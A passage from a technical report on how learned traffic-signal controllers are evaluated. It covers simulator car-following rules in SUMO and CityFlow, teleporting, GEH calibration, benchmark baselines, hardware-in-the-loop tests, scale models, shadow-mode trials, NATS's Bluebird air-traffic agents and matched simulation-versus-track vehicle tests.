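The simulator then advances in steps, often of one second. At each step every driver picks a new speed based on the positions at the end of the previous step, and all the vehicles move together, so no driver can react faster than one step. SUMO's *Safety* page warns that with steps of a tenth of a second, simulated drivers react far faster than people do, unless the modeller sets a longer interval between their decisions.

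SUMO's drivers change lanes to stay on their route or to overtake. In CityFlow, a vehicle changing lanes first places a "shadow" copy of itself in the new lane so that the drivers there leave room. The copy replaces the original when the manoeuvre ends. A learned controller receives readings from either simulator and sends it signal commands through a programming interface.

### The safe-speed rule

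Both simulators' default rule for following the vehicle ahead descends from work by the physicist Stefan Krauß in the late 1990s. Drivers go as fast as they can while still being able to stop if the vehicle in front brakes. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, write the condition, when both vehicles brake equally hard, as

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2b) + g

Here v is the follower's speed, V the leader's speed, g the gap between them, b the braking rate and τ the headway, which acts as a reaction time. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop, which is its braking distance plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. The right side is the distance available, which is the gap plus the leader's braking distance.

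Solving this for v involves a square root, which was slow to compute at the time, so Krauß used an approximation:

safe speed = V + (g − Vτ) / ((v + V)/(2b) + τ)

Suppose a leader is travelling at 10 m/s and a follower at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, with a reaction time of 1 second and SUMO's default braking rate for cars, 4.5 m/s². The numerator of the fraction is 20 − 10 = 10, and the denominator is 25/9 + 1 ≈ 3.78. The safe speed is therefore 10 + 10/3.78, or about 12.6 m/s, so the follower must slow by 2.4 m/s in the next second, roughly half the reduction possible at that braking rate.

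The program also caps the new speed at the speed limit and at what the engine can reach in one step. It then subtracts a random amount to represent imperfect driving. This can make drivers slower than the safe speed but never faster, so it doesn't represent dangerous driving.

SUMO's present default no longer uses Krauß's approximation. It works out braking distances in whole time steps, as the simulated vehicles actually move. CityFlow solves a slightly different equation again. The same situation gives four answers:

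| Version of the rule | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| Krauß's approximation | 12.6 m/s |
| Exact solution of the condition above | 12.8 m/s |
| SUMO's stepwise version, one-second steps | 13.3 m/s |
| CityFlow | 12.5 m/s |

The spread is small for one pair of vehicles. But every driver in a queue applies the rule every second, so such differences can affect how many vehicles get through a green light.

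In SUMO, the gap in these formulas is the distance between bumpers minus a minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres. The program subtracts this minimum so that drivers always keep at least that much distance in reserve, according to a programmers' note hosted by the Eclipse Foundation.

### Why "no crashes" is not evidence of safety

Krauß proved that if all vehicles start at or below their safe speeds, the rule keeps them there, and no vehicle hits the one in front. Erdmann and Wagner list two conditions: the time step must not exceed τ, and the follower must not be able to brake harder than the leader.

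The condition on braking is needed because the rule only checks where the vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, one metre apart. The leader brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 67 metres. The follower reacts after a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 53 metres, behind the leader's final position. But in that first second the leader covers 18.5 metres and the follower 20, so they collide. SUMO prevents this by calculating the follower's gap as if the leader could brake at least as hard as the follower, which in this example would require a gap of 20 metres.

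Because the proof does not depend on the signals, simulated drivers keep their distance from the vehicle ahead whether the controller is good, poor, or picks phases at random. A test result supports a claim of safety only if an unsafe controller would have been less likely to produce it. If safe and unsafe controllers would both almost certainly finish a simulated year without a rear-end crash, such a year gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

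By default, SUMO treats a collision mainly as a sign of a fault in the model. It registers one when two vehicles on the same road come closer than their minimum gap, even if they have not touched, because the default car-following rule should never allow this. It then "teleports" the rear vehicle to the next road on its route, so no wreck blocks traffic. Inside junctions, where a signal controller's worst mistakes would show, SUMO checks for collisions only if the user switches the check on. With the check off, a signal program that gave green to two crossing streams could cause collisions that never appeared in the results. When a vehicle hits a pedestrian, SUMO issues a warning by default.

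Some dangerous signal settings produce warnings in the simulator's log. According to SUMO's documentation, a yellow phase that is too short for the speed of the traffic causes emergency braking and sometimes rear-end collisions. Frequent emergency-braking warnings are therefore a good reason to reject a controller, though their absence does little to justify accepting it.

A modeller can set SUMO's drivers to misjudge distances, run a red light for some seconds after it changes, or ignore other vehicles at a junction with a chosen probability. The number of crashes then depends heavily on the values the modeller chooses. Erdmann and Wagner call the crash-free rule a "show-stopper" for safety modelling, but they consider the alternative a great deal of work, because researchers can observe how drivers respond but not the misperceptions behind the response. Finding that one controller has fewer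 crashes than another across a wide range of plausible error rates is more informative than any single crash count.

### Vehicles that disappear from the queue

SUMO also teleports stuck vehicles. If the first vehicle at a junction stands still for more than 300 seconds, SUMO treats this as gridlock and moves the vehicle to the next free road on its route. If there is no room, SUMO keeps the vehicle outside the network and moves it along its route at the average speed of the traffic until a space opens.

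Teleporting can make a bad policy look better than it is. Suppose a policy keeps a side road on red for half an hour. After five minutes, SUMO may remove the first vehicle in each lane, and the next one moves up to the line, which resets its waiting-time counter. The side road then loses a vehicle from each lane every five minutes or so without getting a green light, and the queue never becomes as long as it would on the street. Some of SUMO's output files count teleports, but the one that records individual vehicle positions omits vehicles while they are teleporting.

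Turning teleporting off can also cause problems. In a mailing-list exchange, the Eclipse Foundation's *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), a user who had done so found that rush-hour traffic locked up at roundabouts and stopped moving. The developer who replied knew of no study of how much teleporting is acceptable, but said the developers' rule of thumb for large simulations was to tolerate it below 0.1 per cent of traffic. At a junction that serves 36,000 vehicles a day, that means fewer than 36 vehicles. Reported delays are easier to trust when the number of teleports is reported with them.

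### What CityFlow leaves out

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019) built the simulator described in *CityFlow* because SUMO ran only about three steps a second on a grid of 900 junctions with tens of thousands of vehicles. CityFlow ran 72 steps a second on the same grid, using eight processor threads.

Much of this gain comes without any loss of realism. CityFlow divides the work between threads, and it splits lanes into short segments so that a vehicle changing lanes has to search only the nearest few. It also calculates in advance where paths cross inside each junction. Junctions and lane changes take up about two-thirds of SUMO's computing time, so speeding those up helps more than a faster car-following formula.

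The rest of the difference comes from what CityFlow does not simulate. Chen and colleagues list pavements, cycle lanes, ramps, pedestrians, cyclists, buses, emergency vehicles and randomly generated routes as missing. They also say that CityFlow has no yellow lights and that its drivers change lanes only to follow their route. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CityFlow, say instead that vehicles stop at yellow if they can and may move to a lane with more free space. Different versions or settings may explain the disagreement. According to CityFlow's *Quick Start* guide, lane changing is off unless the user turns it on.

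Such omissions can change what a policy learns. If the simulator has no pedestrians, a policy can leave them no time to cross without adding any delay. If it has no yellow light, it understates the delay caused by frequent switching, as it did when the starting delay was missing in the earlier calibration example.

There is little evidence that CityFlow is realistic. Zhang and colleagues compared its average trip times with SUMO's at five levels of traffic. The two differed by 0.07 per cent at 100 vehicles an hour and by 1.06 per cent at 500. Trips took 41 seconds at the lowest level and 46 at the highest, so there was little congestion in any of these tests. Both programs also use versions of the same car-following rule. Chen and colleagues found significant differences between the two programs in finer measures, such as the number of vehicles queuing in each lane.

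In *FutureLight*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give up even more detail during training. They replace the microscopic simulator with one in which a statistical model predicts how long each vehicle will take to travel along a lane, and they report training more than 30 times faster. Such a simulator does not model how vehicles follow one another, so it can estimate delays but not near misses.

### Calibration and the GEH statistic

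Traffic engineers commonly check a simulator against traffic counts with the GEH statistic, named after Geoffrey E. Havers. For a simulated flow m and a counted flow c, both in vehicles per hour,

GEH = √( 2(m − c)² / (m + c) )

A simulated flow of 1,000 vehicles per hour against a count of 850 gives a GEH statistic of √(2 × 22,500 / 1,850) = 4.93, just under the usual limit of 5.

The statistic divides the difference between the simulated and counted flows by the square root of their average, because random variation in a count grows roughly with its square root. It therefore allows large percentage errors on quiet roads. A simulated flow of 155 passes against a count of 100, an error of 55 per cent, while against a count of 2,000 any flow above about 2,230 fails, an error of less than 12 per cent.

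The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* recommends a GEH below 5 for more than 85 per cent of the flows checked. This guidance is for models that assign trips to routes across a region, but similar limits are used for microsimulation. TxDOT's criteria for projects outside federal review require a GEH below 3 on all state roads and below 5 on at least 85 per cent of local roads. TxDOT computes GEH per lane, so the same error gives a lower value on a multi-lane road. If the 1,000 and 850 vehicles in the example were spread over two lanes, the GEH would be 3.49 instead of 4.93.

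The British guidance also has an alternative test, under which simulated flows between 700 and 2,700 should be within 15 per cent of the count. The example is out by 17.6 per cent and fails this test, but the department treats a flow as satisfactory if it meets either one. The department warns that meeting the criteria "does not guarantee" that a model is fit for purpose, that a model which misses them may still be usable, and that modellers should not treat them as a target.

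Matching flows is an especially weak test for signal control. As long as a junction can serve every vehicle that arrives, the flow out equals the flow in, which the modeller supplied. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a June 2026 study, simulated a junction in Kuwait under three controllers. The junction served an average of between 36,223 and 36,228 vehicles a day under each, so a GEH test could not distinguish between them, but the average delay ranged from 27 to 51 seconds. To check a simulated delay, an engineer has to compare queues, journey times or the rate at which vehicles cross the stop line on green with real measurements.

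American federal guidance has moved away from GEH. In 2019 the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) set out to replace subjective criteria with statistical ones based on observed data, and to put more weight on how bottlenecks form and clear. As TxDOT describes the new method, the modeller picks one representative day from a group of similar days. The variation among those days sets a band around each measurement, such as the travel time in each interval. At least 95 per cent of the simulated values must fall within two standard deviations of the chosen day and about two-thirds within one, and two further tests limit the average error. A simulator is less likely to pass these tests just because the modeller entered the right demand, since its values will fall outside the band if it gets the start or end of the queue wrong.

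### What the benchmarks have found

Researchers in early studies often made up their own road networks, so their results were hard to compare. In 2021 James Ault and Guni Sharon released RESCO, a shared set of SUMO networks with ready-made learning algorithms. It includes two invented grids of 16 junctions and parts of a model of the German city of Ingolstadt. One grid has 1,473 vehicles spread evenly over its roads. The other has 2,484, which alternate between main and side roads, and Chen and colleagues note that the resulting congestion made the learned controllers perform worse. Ault and Sharon also found that earlier algorithms performed poorly with different detectors or less regular junctions. LibSignal followed in 2022 and runs the same algorithms in both SUMO and CityFlow.

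These benchmarks mainly compare learning algorithms with one another, but a road authority would rather know whether any of them beats its existing signals. According to Kwesiga and colleagues, whose March 2026 study used the invented crossroads described earlier, researchers have often compared learned policies only with fixed-time plans, although actuated signals are the normal practice. Three recent studies use a harder test.

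Kwesiga and colleagues optimised the actuated signal separately for each pattern of demand. They ran each controller ten times for two simulated hours. On the demand pattern the policy had trained on, average delay fell on all eight movements, by 11 to 32 per cent. It fell least on the busy main road and most on the side road and the left turns.

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter, 2025) modelled seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta using Vissim, a commercial simulator. They used drone footage to calibrate speeds and the gaps between vehicles leaving a queue. They compared learned control with the city's actual timing plan, which ran on an emulator of the city's controller software. Learned control cut travel time along the avenue by 2 per cent in the direction the plan favoured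 and by 24 per cent in the other. It also reduced delay on the cross streets.

The Kuwait study used a real junction layout and real hourly traffic counts. Its policy chose only the length of each green light, between 15 and 60 seconds, and left the order of the phases fixed. The average delay was 27.2 seconds, 34 per cent less than the 41.5 seconds under a controller that the study calls actuated and 46 per cent less than the 50.7 seconds under fixed timings. However, the simulated drivers all had identical cars, followed SUMO's default behaviour and obeyed the signals. Nobody had checked the rate at which simulated vehicles left the queue, or the share that turned, against the real junction.

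A US government database of the benefits of transport technology also includes simulated results, such as USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026). The entry reports that, for 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue, total time spent fell by 18.5 per cent, from about 2,303 hours under the city's plan to 1,878. Its headline gives this as "up to 19 percent". It is clearly labelled as a simulation, but someone who copies only the percentage into a business case could easily mistake it for a measurement of real traffic.

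### Were the opponents well tuned?

A percentage improvement depends as much on the old controller as on the new one. The Kuwait study's "actuated" signal is not the usual kind, which extends a green while vehicles keep arriving. It sets the length of the green from the number of vehicles queuing for it:

green = 15 + 45 × min(Q/50, 1) seconds

A queue of 10 gets 24 seconds and a queue of 25 gets 37.5. The study tuned the rule's one adjustable number, 50, by a search over the full day's traffic, but used the same value for every approach, from a four-lane main road to a two-lane side road. The policy's 34 per cent improvement is relative to this rule, and its performance against an ordinary actuated signal is unknown. The fixed-time plan was an even weaker baseline because it kept the same green times for 24 hours, whereas cities commonly switch plans by time of day.

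The March 2026 study used a much better baseline, an actuated signal, but Kwesiga and colleagues optimised its timings in Synchro, a signal-design package with its own traffic model, before testing it in SUMO. Their policy had trained in SUMO for up to 5,000 simulated hours, so only the policy had adapted to the test environment. It also received a count of the vehicles in every lane, which would require cameras or connected vehicles on a real street. Part of the 11 to 32 per cent improvement may come from these advantages rather than from learning itself. Optimising the actuated signal's settings in SUMO, with a similar amount of computing time, would show how much.

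Kwesiga and colleagues compared their policy with a signal plan that engineers had installed in Atlanta, which makes the comparison more relevant to that city. But they took their traffic volumes from a single afternoon in April 2023 and acknowledge that the plan may have been designed for a different typical day. The policy, by contrast, was trained in a model of that afternoon. The pattern of the gains also suggests that much of the improvement came from the engineers' choice to coordinate the signals for one direction of travel, because the policy hardly improved on the plan in that direction.

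### Do the results hold for other seeds and other traffic?

In the Kuwait study, the policy's delay had a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds across five random seeds, which the paper presents as proof of statistical reliability. The seeds are listed as evaluation seeds, so they varied vehicle arrivals but not the policy. An average over 36,000 vehicles will barely change from one draw of arrivals to the next. The figure does not measure how much retraining the policy from a different random start would change the delay. If retraining typically moved the delay by 3 seconds in either direction, the improvement over the queue-based rule could be anywhere from 27 to 42 per cent, and testing with five evaluation seeds would not detect this variation. The March 2026 and Atlanta studies have the same limitation, with ten test runs for each trained policy.

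Researchers have given more attention to changes in demand. In Kuwait, the policy produced 26 per cent less delay than the queue-based rule when traffic was 15 per cent lighter than in training, and 37 per cent less when it was 15 per cent heavier. A policy trained only on weekdays also reduced weekend delay, by 25 per cent on Friday and 34 per cent on Saturday. In Atlanta, the learned controller still performed better with 5 per cent more traffic and with 10 per cent less.

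These tests changed the amount of traffic or its timing over the day. Changing where the traffic goes is a harder test. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single pattern of origins and destinations and another on three, then tested both on patterns that neither had seen. On the least familiar pattern, the policy trained on one pattern did worse than the actuated signal on the eastbound through and left-turn movements. The policy trained on three beat the actuated signal on most movements, with no real loss of performance on the original pattern.

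All the demand patterns in that study kept the junction between 50 and 105 per cent of its capacity. The researchers chose this range because controllers behave much alike outside it. In light traffic the minimum green times determine most of the timing, and in severe congestion every phase runs to its maximum length. The range is sensible for comparing controllers, but a city estimating its annual saving also has to count the quiet hours, when there is little to gain.

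The choice of reward can matter more than any of this. The Kuwait study retrained its policy without the penalties for queues and waiting, rewarding it only for vehicles served. Average delay rose from 27.8 seconds to 76.6, compared with 49.1 under the fixed-time plan. The junction serves nearly the same number of vehicles whatever the controller does, so that reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

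### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Simulated vehicles rarely crash, so researchers study safety by counting near misses. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present speeds. It equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. Analysts often count anything below 1.5 seconds as a conflict. SUMO can record time to collision, headways and braking rates under the name "surrogate safety measures".

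The problem with the safe-speed rule also affects these measures. In the worked example, the rule slows the follower to 12.6 m/s. If the leader continues at 10 m/s, the gap a second later is 17.4 metres and the time to collision has risen to about 6.5 seconds. The signals played no part in this increase. Simulated drivers aren't distracted by their phones, so they don't produce the very short times to collision that come before many real crashes. When every driver obeys the signals, as in the Kuwait study, there are also no conflicts caused by running a red light.

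In a 2008 study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Douglas Gettman and colleagues tested how well simulated conflicts predict real crashes. They simulated 83 signalised crossroads and compared the number of conflicts at each with its crash record. Conflicts explained about 41 per cent of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a conventional formula that used only traffic volumes explained about 68 per cent. Traffic volumes were therefore a better guide than the simulation to which junctions were most dangerous. The simulations also produced too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths, whose collisions cause some of the worst injuries at junctions.

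That study compared different junctions, whereas a test of a learned controller compares two controllers at the same junction with the same traffic. Traffic volume therefore can't explain a difference in conflicts, so the difference may be informative. If a policy changes phase twice as often, more drivers have to brake for a red light, and the simulator will register more close approaches from behind. On the street this would probably mean more rear-end crashes, though only crash records from a field deployment could confirm it.

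## Tests with real equipment, scale models and live data

Before deploying a controller on the street, engineers can run tests that replace part of the simulation with something real. They can connect a real signal controller, build the roads and vehicles at a small scale, feed the policy live data without carrying out its commands, or repeat a simulated scenario on a test track. Al Rafi and colleagues traced the sim-to-real gap to mismatches in what the controller observes, how its commands take effect, how traffic responds and what the reward measures. Each type of test covers only some of these mismatches.

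### A real signal controller connected to a simulator

The traffic signal controller at a junction is a small computer with its own timing rules. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect it to a simulator. Simulated vehicles drive over simulated detectors, the real controller receives the detector signals and changes phase, and the simulated drivers respond to the new lights. Engineers have long tested timing plans this way, loading each plan before the run starts. A learned policy is harder to test because it may choose a new phase every few seconds, while commercial controllers are designed to follow a plan.

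Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, connected SUMO to a commercial Econolite Cobalt controller in a laboratory cabinet without lamps. They gave the controller no timing plan, so it served whichever phases a program on a laptop requested. The program sent these requests using NTCIP, a family of American standards for communicating with roadside equipment.

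When the policy picks a pair of phases, the program checks that they don't conflict and sends the request to the controller. The controller ends the current green, shows three seconds of yellow and two of red, and then starts the new green. Meanwhile, the program reads the state of the signals ten times a second and passes it to SUMO. The program drops any further request from the policy until the requested green appears.

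In a software-only test, the simulator carries out a request immediately. Here the program took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds to confirm each change. That includes five seconds of yellow and red, plus a small delay caused mainly by the interval between readings. The policy made a decision every ten seconds, so if it changed phase every time, it would spend about half its time on yellow and red.

The program stops sending commands if the controller fails to answer five times in a row, if the requested phases do not appear within ten seconds, or if SUMO takes longer than real time to calculate five successive steps, so that the simulated clock falls behind the real one. Commands resume only when a person or another program calls a recovery function. On a street, the controller would need a fallback timing plan until then.

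Even the check for conflicting phases can contain a mistake. The table in Zhang and colleagues' paper marks phases 1 and 5 as conflicting, although the experiments ran them together, and phases 1 and 2 as compatible, although they must never be green together. The table's ones and zeros are probably reversed only in print, because a program that used the printed table would have refused every pair of phases in the experiments. But the same mistake in a working check would allow crossing streams of traffic to have a green light at the same time. Street cabinets contain a separate unit that monitors for such conflicts.

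After the policy chose an action, the program took less than a millisecond on average to send the command. Zhang and colleagues caution that this short delay doesn't guarantee full synchronisation, because the measurement leaves out the controller's reply and the phase change.

For conventional signals, real hardware may hardly change the average results. An early study, *A Real-Time Simulation Environment for Evaluating Traffic Signal Systems*, found no significant difference in traffic performance between a real controller and the simulator's emulation of one. Hardware is mainly useful for exposing faults, which have more chances to occur with a learned policy because it sends commands so often. A 2017 poster, *Development of CID-free hardware in the loop simulation framework*, lists communication lag and missed detections among the known problems. A five-metre car travelling at 15 m/s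 takes a third of a second to pass a point, so a link that sampled a detector once a second would miss about two cars in three. Al Rafi and colleagues found in simulation that late commands did more harm than any other mismatch they tested, while limits on which phase may follow which were among the least harmful.

*MDRC* (2026) describes a set-up with more real equipment than this. It is at a working junction and has real roadside sensors, a small on-site computer, a central server and a commercial signal controller. When some sensors become unreliable, the software reconstructs their readings before the policy receives them. The on-site computer checks the phase that the policy recommends, and the commercial controller still enforces its own timing limits. The set-up therefore tests how the policy gets its observations as well as how its commands are carried out, but *MDRC* presents it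 only as evidence that a prototype is feasible. The Lemgo study used less real equipment. Müller and colleagues ran the engineers' signal logic as software, which tests the rules but not the physical controller or its wiring.

The method can also test controllers that aren't learned. Minnesota's transport department used it for max-pressure control, a hand-written rule that sets traffic signals from vehicle counts upstream and downstream. According to the department's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024), researchers had tested the rule extensively in simulation but never on actual signals in the United States. Power engineers connect real controllers and protective relays to simulated grids. In what *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) calls controller hardware-in-the-loop, the device and the simulator exchange only low-voltage signals,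 so engineers can simulate a severe fault without endangering a real network.

Hardware tests are slow because a real controller runs in real time. Training the Lemgo policy on hardware would take the full 97 days. Researchers therefore train in software and use the hardware only to test the finished policy. The vehicles are usually still simulated, so the test can't show how real traffic responds. Al Rafi and colleagues add that such systems typically serve one site and are tested only as a whole, so it is hard to tell which improvement reduced the gap.

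### A small road network in a laboratory

A scale model replaces the simulated vehicles with physical ones. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes LibSignal++, a model road network 14 feet (4.3 metres) square with cameras and real traffic signal controllers. The vehicles are Duckiebots, small robot cars from the educational platform Duckietown. Image-recognition software finds them in the camera pictures, and an indoor positioning system tracks their actual positions, so researchers can measure how often the camera-based detection is wrong. They can also deliberately corrupt the sensor readings or rearrange the roads.

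In Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment*, the team ran three control policies repeatedly on a scale model and measured throughput, waiting time and battery use. The results varied little enough for the team to call the model reproducible. All three policies followed hand-written rules, and the team planned to test learned ones later. The tests so far show that the model can be used to compare controllers consistently, but not that the controller that performs best on it would also perform best on a street.

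A scale model tests the cameras, the image recognition and the delays between them and the signals, using real light and real machines. It tests traffic behaviour much less well. Software controls how the robots follow one another, so a programmer chooses how cautious they are, as with SUMO's drivers. Stopping distances also don't shrink in proportion to the model if the braking rate stays the same. A full-sized car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4.5 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. On a 1:25 model, the equivalent speed is 0.6 m/s, and a robot braking at the same rate would stop in four centimetres, which represents only one metre of road. The programmer can make the robot brake more gently, but then the stopping distance is an assumption, as it was in the simulator.

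### Live data without control

In an open-loop test, or shadow mode, a controller receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out. This is a good test of observation because the inputs contain all the noise and faults of the real sensors. It also shows whether the program can keep up with events and how often it requests something forbidden. The Interstate 24 speed-limit controllers went through an open-loop stage before they began changing the signs.

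But an open-loop test can't show how the system would respond to the controller's own actions. Suppose a side road receives six vehicles a minute and the existing signal clears them once a minute. A learned policy receives the same detector data and, because the side-road queue is short, keeps recommending five more seconds of green for the main road. Each recommendation looks reasonable. If the policy controlled the signal, the queue might reach 20 vehicles before the side road got a green light, or the side road might never get one. The test can't show which would happen, because the existing signal keeps clearing the queue and the policy is never tested on a queue of more than six vehicles.

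The problem remains even if the policy usually agrees with the old controller. A policy that makes a decision every second and agrees 99 per cent of the time would still disagree about 42 times in a 70-minute run. After the first disagreement, the live data no longer match what would have happened at the junction under the policy. A policy that always agreed would avoid this difficulty but would perform no better than the old controller.

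Project Bluebird, a British study of air traffic control, aims to combine live data with a simulator. NATS, which provides most of Britain's air traffic control, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They have built a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulator that represents the real airspace and draws on its data. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe a live trial planned for 2026. Flight data would leave the control centre at Swanwick over a one-way link. An AI agent would then direct simulated copies of the aircraft in the twin, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the human controllers handling the real aircraft.

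Unlike a plain open-loop test, the twin responds to the agent's actions. If the agent turns an aircraft left where the human turned it right, the simulated aircraft flies left. From then on, live data no longer describe that aircraft, so the accuracy of its simulated path depends on the twin. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that the twin uses a learned model of aircraft performance to represent uncertainty, since human controllers don't know exactly how fast a pilot will climb or how strong the wind is.

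A city could test a learned controller for a junction by copying the live queues into a simulator every few minutes and running the controller from there. Short runs would limit the build-up of simulator errors but would miss a side-road queue that grows over an hour.

The live trial was still an aim in January 2026, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two prizes for the project in March, and NATS (2026) described showing it to visitors at its research laboratory in June, but neither update included a result from live traffic. Earlier trials used historical flights. In one, an agent handled traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on the agent's performance.

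### The trainee controllers' exam

The most detailed Bluebird results come from *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), in which Carvell, Thomas and colleagues gave two agents a version of the simulator exam that NATS uses for its own trainees. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for good flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. Neither is a learned controller in the sense used here, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about the testing method.

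Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises in a fictional sector of airspace. Instructors graded the runs, and a certified assessor decided whether each skill was satisfactory. In January 2025, the assessor rated Falcon satisfactory only in coordination with neighbouring sectors, and rated Hawk satisfactory in none of the skills. Hawk's developers then revised it. In August, it was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination but still not in safety, and a pass requires a satisfactory rating in every skill.

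The agents failed on safety even though the assessors noted no loss of separation, meaning that aircraft always stayed at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Controllers must also give instructions that would remain safe if a pilot responded slowly or the weather changed, and the assessors found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this. A simulator that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score. The exam therefore tests for the fourth mismatch, between the score and what the operator wants, which a hardware test does not.

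Human grading has its own errors. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, and their scores agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. The instructors were about as consistent in grading machines as in grading trainees.

Carvell and colleagues also tested whether the twin reproduced the college's exercises. They fed it the instructions from 46 trainee runs and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, and at least 92 per cent of aircraft in each exercise stayed within limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. The team checked the rest by hand. The limits are generous, because two aircraft each misplaced by 2.5 miles could lose the whole five-mile separation between them. The original paths also came from the college's simulator, so the comparison shows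 that two simulators agree but doesn't test either against real aircraft.

The exam also revealed a timing problem. In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to shorten one agent's planning horizon so that it could keep up with the instructor in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power, not the agent's method. A simulator that pauses while the agent computes would have hidden the problem. Although Cannon calls the exam a "live trial", it used no live traffic.

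### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

In a matched test, researchers run a scenario in a simulator, reproduce it physically and compare the results. Of the four designs, only this one directly tests how a full-sized physical system responds to the controller's actions. The clearest examples are tests of individual vehicles.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they stopped. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2 per cent of the simulations. The researchers then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on a Californian test track,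 using a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

Of eight track runs of versions that had failed in simulation, five (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, including one collision. Of 15 track runs of versions that had been safe in simulation, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. If the simulation results had been unrelated to safety on the track, the chance of five or more of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight would have been less than 1 per cent. The simulator was therefore good at finding dangerous cases, though the sample is too small to estimate either percentage precisely.

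The simulation was less good at ruling danger out. About 1,268 of the versions were safe in simulation. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, about 85 failures would be hidden among them, compared with 16 real failures among the versions that failed in simulation. The true number is probably lower, since the researchers chose the versions used in ten of the 15 runs because they were close to failure. Even a low error rate among the "safe" versions can account for most of the real danger, because there are so many of them.

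Repeated runs of one version also differed. In one case, the car passed 4.8 metres from the pedestrian in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres away on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Two unsafe runs of one version also had different causes. In the first, the car failed to detect the pedestrian, and in the second it detected the pedestrian but planned badly.

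To remove differences in the starting conditions, Fremont and colleagues measured the conditions in several track runs and simulated each set five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight slope badly. They concluded that the simulator could find useful tests but was not accurate enough to guarantee safety by itself. Track testing was also slow, taking eight people half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

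Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) compared several measures of a car's motion separately in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*. They tested a learned policy for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on. The policy's developers had reported 90.11 per cent success. In 1,152 new simulated trials, 16.9 per cent met a stricter test, which also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding.

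That fall overstates how badly the policy copes with new roads. As well as the weather, the trials varied two of the policy's own settings, the speed and heading at which it moves to the next stage of the turn. The best combination of settings succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. A quarter of the trials began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably before its suspension had settled, and all of those failed. Excluding them, the best combination succeeded in 75 per cent.

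The researchers then ran the manoeuvre twice with a real Mini Cooper, at a low speed that the simulations had suggested was safe.

| Measure | First real run | Second real run | Average of accepted simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of turning | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
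| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

The change in heading matched well. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also report a match in sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels. They calculated the real car's sideslip from its heading instead of measuring it, so this match adds little to the first. They attribute most of the difference in turning rate to the real car's much lower speed. That explanation is hard to check because there were only two real runs, and the car turned three times as fast in one as in the other.

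The simulated car accelerated sideways far more than the real one but leaned far less, although stronger sideways acceleration makes a real car lean more. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. They argue that only the comparison with the real car exposed the fault, but a simple physics calculation would have revealed a problem earlier. At the study's friction coefficient of 0.9 for dry road, tyres can provide at most about 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, half the simulated value.

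Both studies follow one car for a few seconds. A signal controller affects thousands of vehicles for hours, and no test track can reproduce rush-hour traffic, so the studies' percentages don't apply to junctions or power grids, although their method does. A city can record the arrivals and signal changes of a real hour, feed both into its simulator, and check the simulated queues, discharge rates and braking separately against the real ones. A simulator that reproduces the queues but not the braking could support a claim about delay, but not about near misses. The comparison should cover several similar hours, because one may be unusual, and include conditions in which the simulator predicts no trouble. It would still not show how drivers react to the new controller.

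## Field deployments of learned controllers

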